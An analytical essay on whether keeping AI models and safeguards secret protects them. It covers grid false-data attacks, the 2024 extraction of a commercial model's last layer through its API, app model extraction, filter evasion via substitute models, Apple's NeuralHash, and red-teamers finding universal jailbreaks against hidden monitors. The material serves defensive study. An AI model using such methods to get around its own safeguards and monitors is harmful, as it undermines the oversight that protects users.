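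In the triangle with reactances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, changes of 0, 5 and 4 to the three line readings pass the residual test and lower the estimated angle at bus 3 by 1. Suppose the network flags this attack but would not flag it if the first change were 1. Changes of 1, 5 and 4 break the loop equation, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 is 1.1 and 0.25 × 4 is 1. The attacker can satisfy the equation by reducing the second change to 4.5, but the revised attack also lowers the estimated angle at bus 2 by 0.1, and the network might flag it again.

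An attacker altering an image doesn't face this kind of constraint. In the 300-bus system with 1,122 meters, an attack on the network alone could alter the readings in 1,122 independent ways. If it must also leave the residual unchanged, only 299 remain. Hidden reactances restrict the attack further. If the attacker doesn't know the reactance of line 1–2 in the triangle, the attack is certain to pass only if the first change stays at zero, which rules out the adjustment from 0 to 1. An attacker who can learn the loop equation from recordings regains that option.

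Even with this constraint, an attacker who knows a fixed network's weights can fool it, as in Chen and colleagues' tests. An attacker without the weights could try a query attack, but that is probably much harder in a control centre than on a public AI service, because alarms appear on the operator's screen and the attacker may never learn whether the false readings passed. Each failed attempt also risks starting an investigation. An attacker with enough recorded readings could still train a substitute detector and prepare the attack on it, sending the control centre no false readings until the attack was ready.

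## What deployed AI systems have shown

Companies that sell access to language models usually keep the weights secret, and often the architecture too. When OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, it did not disclose the model's size or design. A year later, researchers copied an entire layer from each of two other OpenAI models using only the interface available to any paying customer.

### The last layer of a commercial language model

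A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token. The length of the list is called the model's hidden dimension, or width. Several open models have a width of only a few thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Wider models usually have more weights, so the width gives an idea of a model's size.

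Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the scores give the width away. Suppose a model has three tokens and two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its last layer computes

s₁ = h₁ + h₂

s₂ = h₁ − h₂

s₃ = 3h₁ + h₂

For every prompt, s₃ equals 2s₁ + s₂, so the scores all lie on one plane, as the three line readings did in the power-grid triangle. Anyone who collects the scores for a few prompts can see this and conclude that there are two hidden numbers. In a real model, the number of independent directions in the scores grows with each new prompt until it reaches the model's width. In an open model with 1.4 billion weights, it stopped growing at about 2,048, the model's true width.

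An attacker can also learn most of the information about the last layer's weights from the plane. Some ambiguity remains because doubling all the weights and halving all the hidden numbers would leave the scores the same. In general, an attacker can recover the weight matrix W only in the form WG, where G is an unknown matrix that mixes the hidden numbers. A blind attacker on a grid similarly can't determine the scale of the reactances.

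The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned every score. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers use to control what a model writes. By combining the two features, the researchers could work out the missing scores. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models that were available in January 2024.

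| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers copied the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. Allowing for the unknown mixing, the typical error in a copied weight was less than 0.001.

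The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, the corresponding layer has about 131 million, or 2%. In the version with 65 billion weights, it has about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the steps in between are nonlinear. They found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although they thought it might help with other attacks. That layer alone would not be enough to compute an adversarial example, which requires every layer.

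### What newer interfaces still reveal

Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness as OpenAI's models, and both companies changed their interfaces before the researchers published. The obvious change was to remove logit bias, but this also took a useful tool away from honest developers. Removing only the log probabilities would have protected the models less, because another version of the attack needed only logit bias, though it cost roughly ten times as much.

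They also suggested that operators disguise a model's width after training by adding false dimensions to the last layer and filling them with random noise too faint to affect the answers much. In a demonstration, this made a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now return the log probability of only the token the model produced, and no longer offer logit bias. The 2024 attack doesn't work on such an interface. Ellis and colleagues partly got around these restrictions by sending the same unusual prompts repeatedly until many different prompts had produced enough of the same tokens. They then compared the scores of those tokens as in the 2024 attack.

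Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, the method's estimate of the width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve, but off by between 49% and 64% for the hardest models. The time a model takes to respond to long inputs depends on its width and number of layers. For models with at least 3 billion weights, measuring this time gave the number of layers and the total number of weights to within about 53% on average, provided the width estimate was accurate.

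The restrictions made the attack much more expensive. To get within 30% of the true width, Ellis and colleagues needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method. Their median budget was about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The earlier attack had found ada's exact width for a dollar. A provider could probably also detect so many strange requests from one customer. Response times are harder to hide than scores, because customers notice when a service is slow. But the timing method has to be calibrated on similar models and equipment, and Ellis and colleagues did not test it on a closed commercial product.

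The providers therefore protected their models' widths quite well by closing the channel that leaked them. But a model's width matters mostly to competitors. In 2026, Nie and colleagues fooled ten commercial models with altered photographs without knowing the width of any model.

### Models inside phone apps

A model that runs on a customer's phone is harder to hide than one on a company's server, because the customer has a copy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) describes the first large survey of how apps protect their models. The researchers found 1,468 apps that used machine learning, and 41% of them did not protect their models, so anyone could extract those models from the apps' installation files.

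The other apps encrypted their models or protected them in some other way, but the researchers still extracted models from 66% of these apps by examining them while they ran, using techniques the researchers call unsophisticated. Encryption is weak protection here because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Including the unprotected apps, models could be extracted from about 80% of all the apps. The remaining 20% withstood these simple techniques but were not tested against stronger ones.

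An attacker who extracts a model has white-box access to it. Replacing the model in an update doesn't help for long, because the attacker can extract the new one the same way. An enclave could keep the decrypted weights out of reach if they fit in its limited memory, a constraint that led researchers to try partial shielding. The survey is several years old, and app developers may protect their models better now.

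### Commercial filters, and which cases become public

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. One ATLAS case study concerns Proofpoint, whose software filters email for businesses. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities that reproduces the case, the filter scored the words in each email and labelled the email as spam if the total was too low.

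Researchers who presented the attack at a conference in 2019 did not have Proofpoint's model, so they built a substitute and used it offline to find which words raised or lowered the score. PromptRiskDB, which also reproduces the ATLAS record, reports that they could then write malicious emails that got past the real filter. Papernot and colleagues carried out the same kind of attack on image classifiers, but this one targeted a product that businesses relied on for security. Hiding the model did not protect the filter, because the substitute was similar enough for the attack to work on both.

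In another case, Microsoft's red team, security staff who attack the company's systems with permission to find weaknesses, attacked one of its Azure cloud services. The team had the target model and its data, and prepared misleading inputs offline. PromptRiskDB reports that it then used an exposed interface to confirm that the inputs worked on the live service. Hiding the weights from customers did not prevent this attack, because the attackers were inside the network and already had them.

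ATLAS can't show how often secrecy works, because people rarely publish failed attacks. If an attacker gives up on a filter that reveals too little, the company may never find out. Successful attacks can also go unreported, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about them and criminals don't normally submit theirs. The collection is small too, with only 31 cases accepted since 2020 by the count of Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one in 2025, although Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE has since added more. The survey of phone apps is better evidence of how often secrecy works, because its figures include the models that the researchers failed to extract.

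### Apple's second hash

In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse in its customers' online photo libraries. Before uploading a photo, each phone would use an algorithm called NeuralHash to calculate a perceptual hash, a short code meant to stay the same when someone resizes or crops the image. The phone would then compare the code with an encrypted list of codes for known images. Apple's servers could read the matches only once an account had more than a set number, initially about 30.

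Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs and found three false matches. To be safe, the company assumed that the true false-match rate could be as high as one in a million, and set the threshold for flagging an account so that the chance of flagging one wrongly would be less than one in a trillion.

That calculation covers accidental matches but not deliberate ones. NeuralHash was to be part of the phone's operating system, where anyone with enough skill could study it. An attacker might alter harmless pictures so that they produced codes on the list, then get 30 or more of them into someone else's photo library.

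To prevent this, Apple planned to check every matching image on its servers with a second hash. Only images that matched both hashes would go to human reviewers, who would make the final decision. Apple's document calls the second hash independent but doesn't say it would be secret. The blog Educated Guesswork argues that it had to be both, because an attacker who knew the second hash might be able to make an image match both hashes. It adds that Apple could have replaced the second hash if it leaked.

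Among the designs that companies have planned for AI products, Apple's is unusually similar to hiding a line reactance. A planted image would have had to pass the hidden check before a human reviewer saw it. Unlike a customer querying a language model, the attacker would have received no response from the check to learn from, and Apple could have replaced the hidden hash without changing anything on customers' phones. An attacker could still have guessed what kind of hash Apple was using and prepared images that matched several likely ones, which is partly why the design included human reviewers.

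The second hash protected only against false accusations. Someone who wanted to store illegal images undetected had to alter them just enough that NeuralHash no longer recognised them, and Apple's servers would then never have run the second hash on them. A grid operator faces the same limit when hidden reactances protect only some buses.

Apple postponed the system within weeks, after privacy campaigners and security researchers objected. It abandoned the system in December 2022, so nobody had the chance to attack the second hash in use.

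### Testers who know what is hidden

Developers of language models also keep their safeguards partly secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new detectors that monitor activity inside the model while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it. OpenAI trains these detectors separately for each model. It published only a summary of its safeguards because the details might help attackers, and it gave the same reason for leaving out details about its GPT-6 models.

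Some outside testers do see such details. Under voluntary agreements, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attack the companies' models and report what they find. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, methods that can get prohibited answers to many different requests. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and information about their safeguards.

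According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company supported the British testers' work on biological weapons by giving them unreleased safeguards, its internal policy guidance, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed faults in its products, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some detectors.

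Anthropic gave testers at US CAISI and UK AISI information about its safeguards, including their design, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its detectors. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this let the testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". They found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one of them, because if it had fixed only that one, similar ones would still have worked.

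CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, shows how early access can help testers find vulnerabilities. CAISI's staff used that access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities, which they first thought were useless because of the product's other protections. They then combined these with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, says the work led to security improvements at both companies.

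Testers with inside knowledge have continued to succeed against newer models:

- In December 2025, the UK government reported that the institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, an increase of about 40 times.
- The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT.
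- According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.
- In several rounds of tests on GPT-5.6, they found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests every time, often within hours. They could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the detectors' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

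Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The British testers' results show that stopping this jailbreak is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop other attacks.

It is hard to tell how much of the testers' success came from knowing the secrets. OpenAI says that some of the 2025 failures would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and neither company has published a comparison in which equally skilled testers attacked the same system with and without the inside information. The testers also received several kinds of help at once, and seeing a safeguard's verdict on every attempt may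 well be more valuable than knowing how the safeguard works. Feng and colleagues used what they learned from each rejection to defeat monitors that look for suspicious series of images.

Other evidence suggests that the strength of a safeguard matters more than its secrecy. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team says that testers took about five hours to find a jailbreak for requests about biological weapons, but about ten minutes to find one for other harmful requests to the same model. Hiding the weights can't explain this thirtyfold difference, because the weights were the same in both cases. The speaker attributes it to the work companies have put into defending against a few kinds of misuse.

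OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, improved similarly. It refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI credits new training methods that make the model itself refuse more reliably. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so the testers' findings remained useful after OpenAI replaced the model they had attacked.

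A real attacker's biggest disadvantage may be the risk of getting caught. By the end of the 2025 tests on biological weapons, the British testers could find a universal jailbreak only by setting off many alarms. They could carry on because OpenAI had switched off account bans. An ordinary customer would probably have been banned before finding the jailbreak, and would have had to start again with another account.
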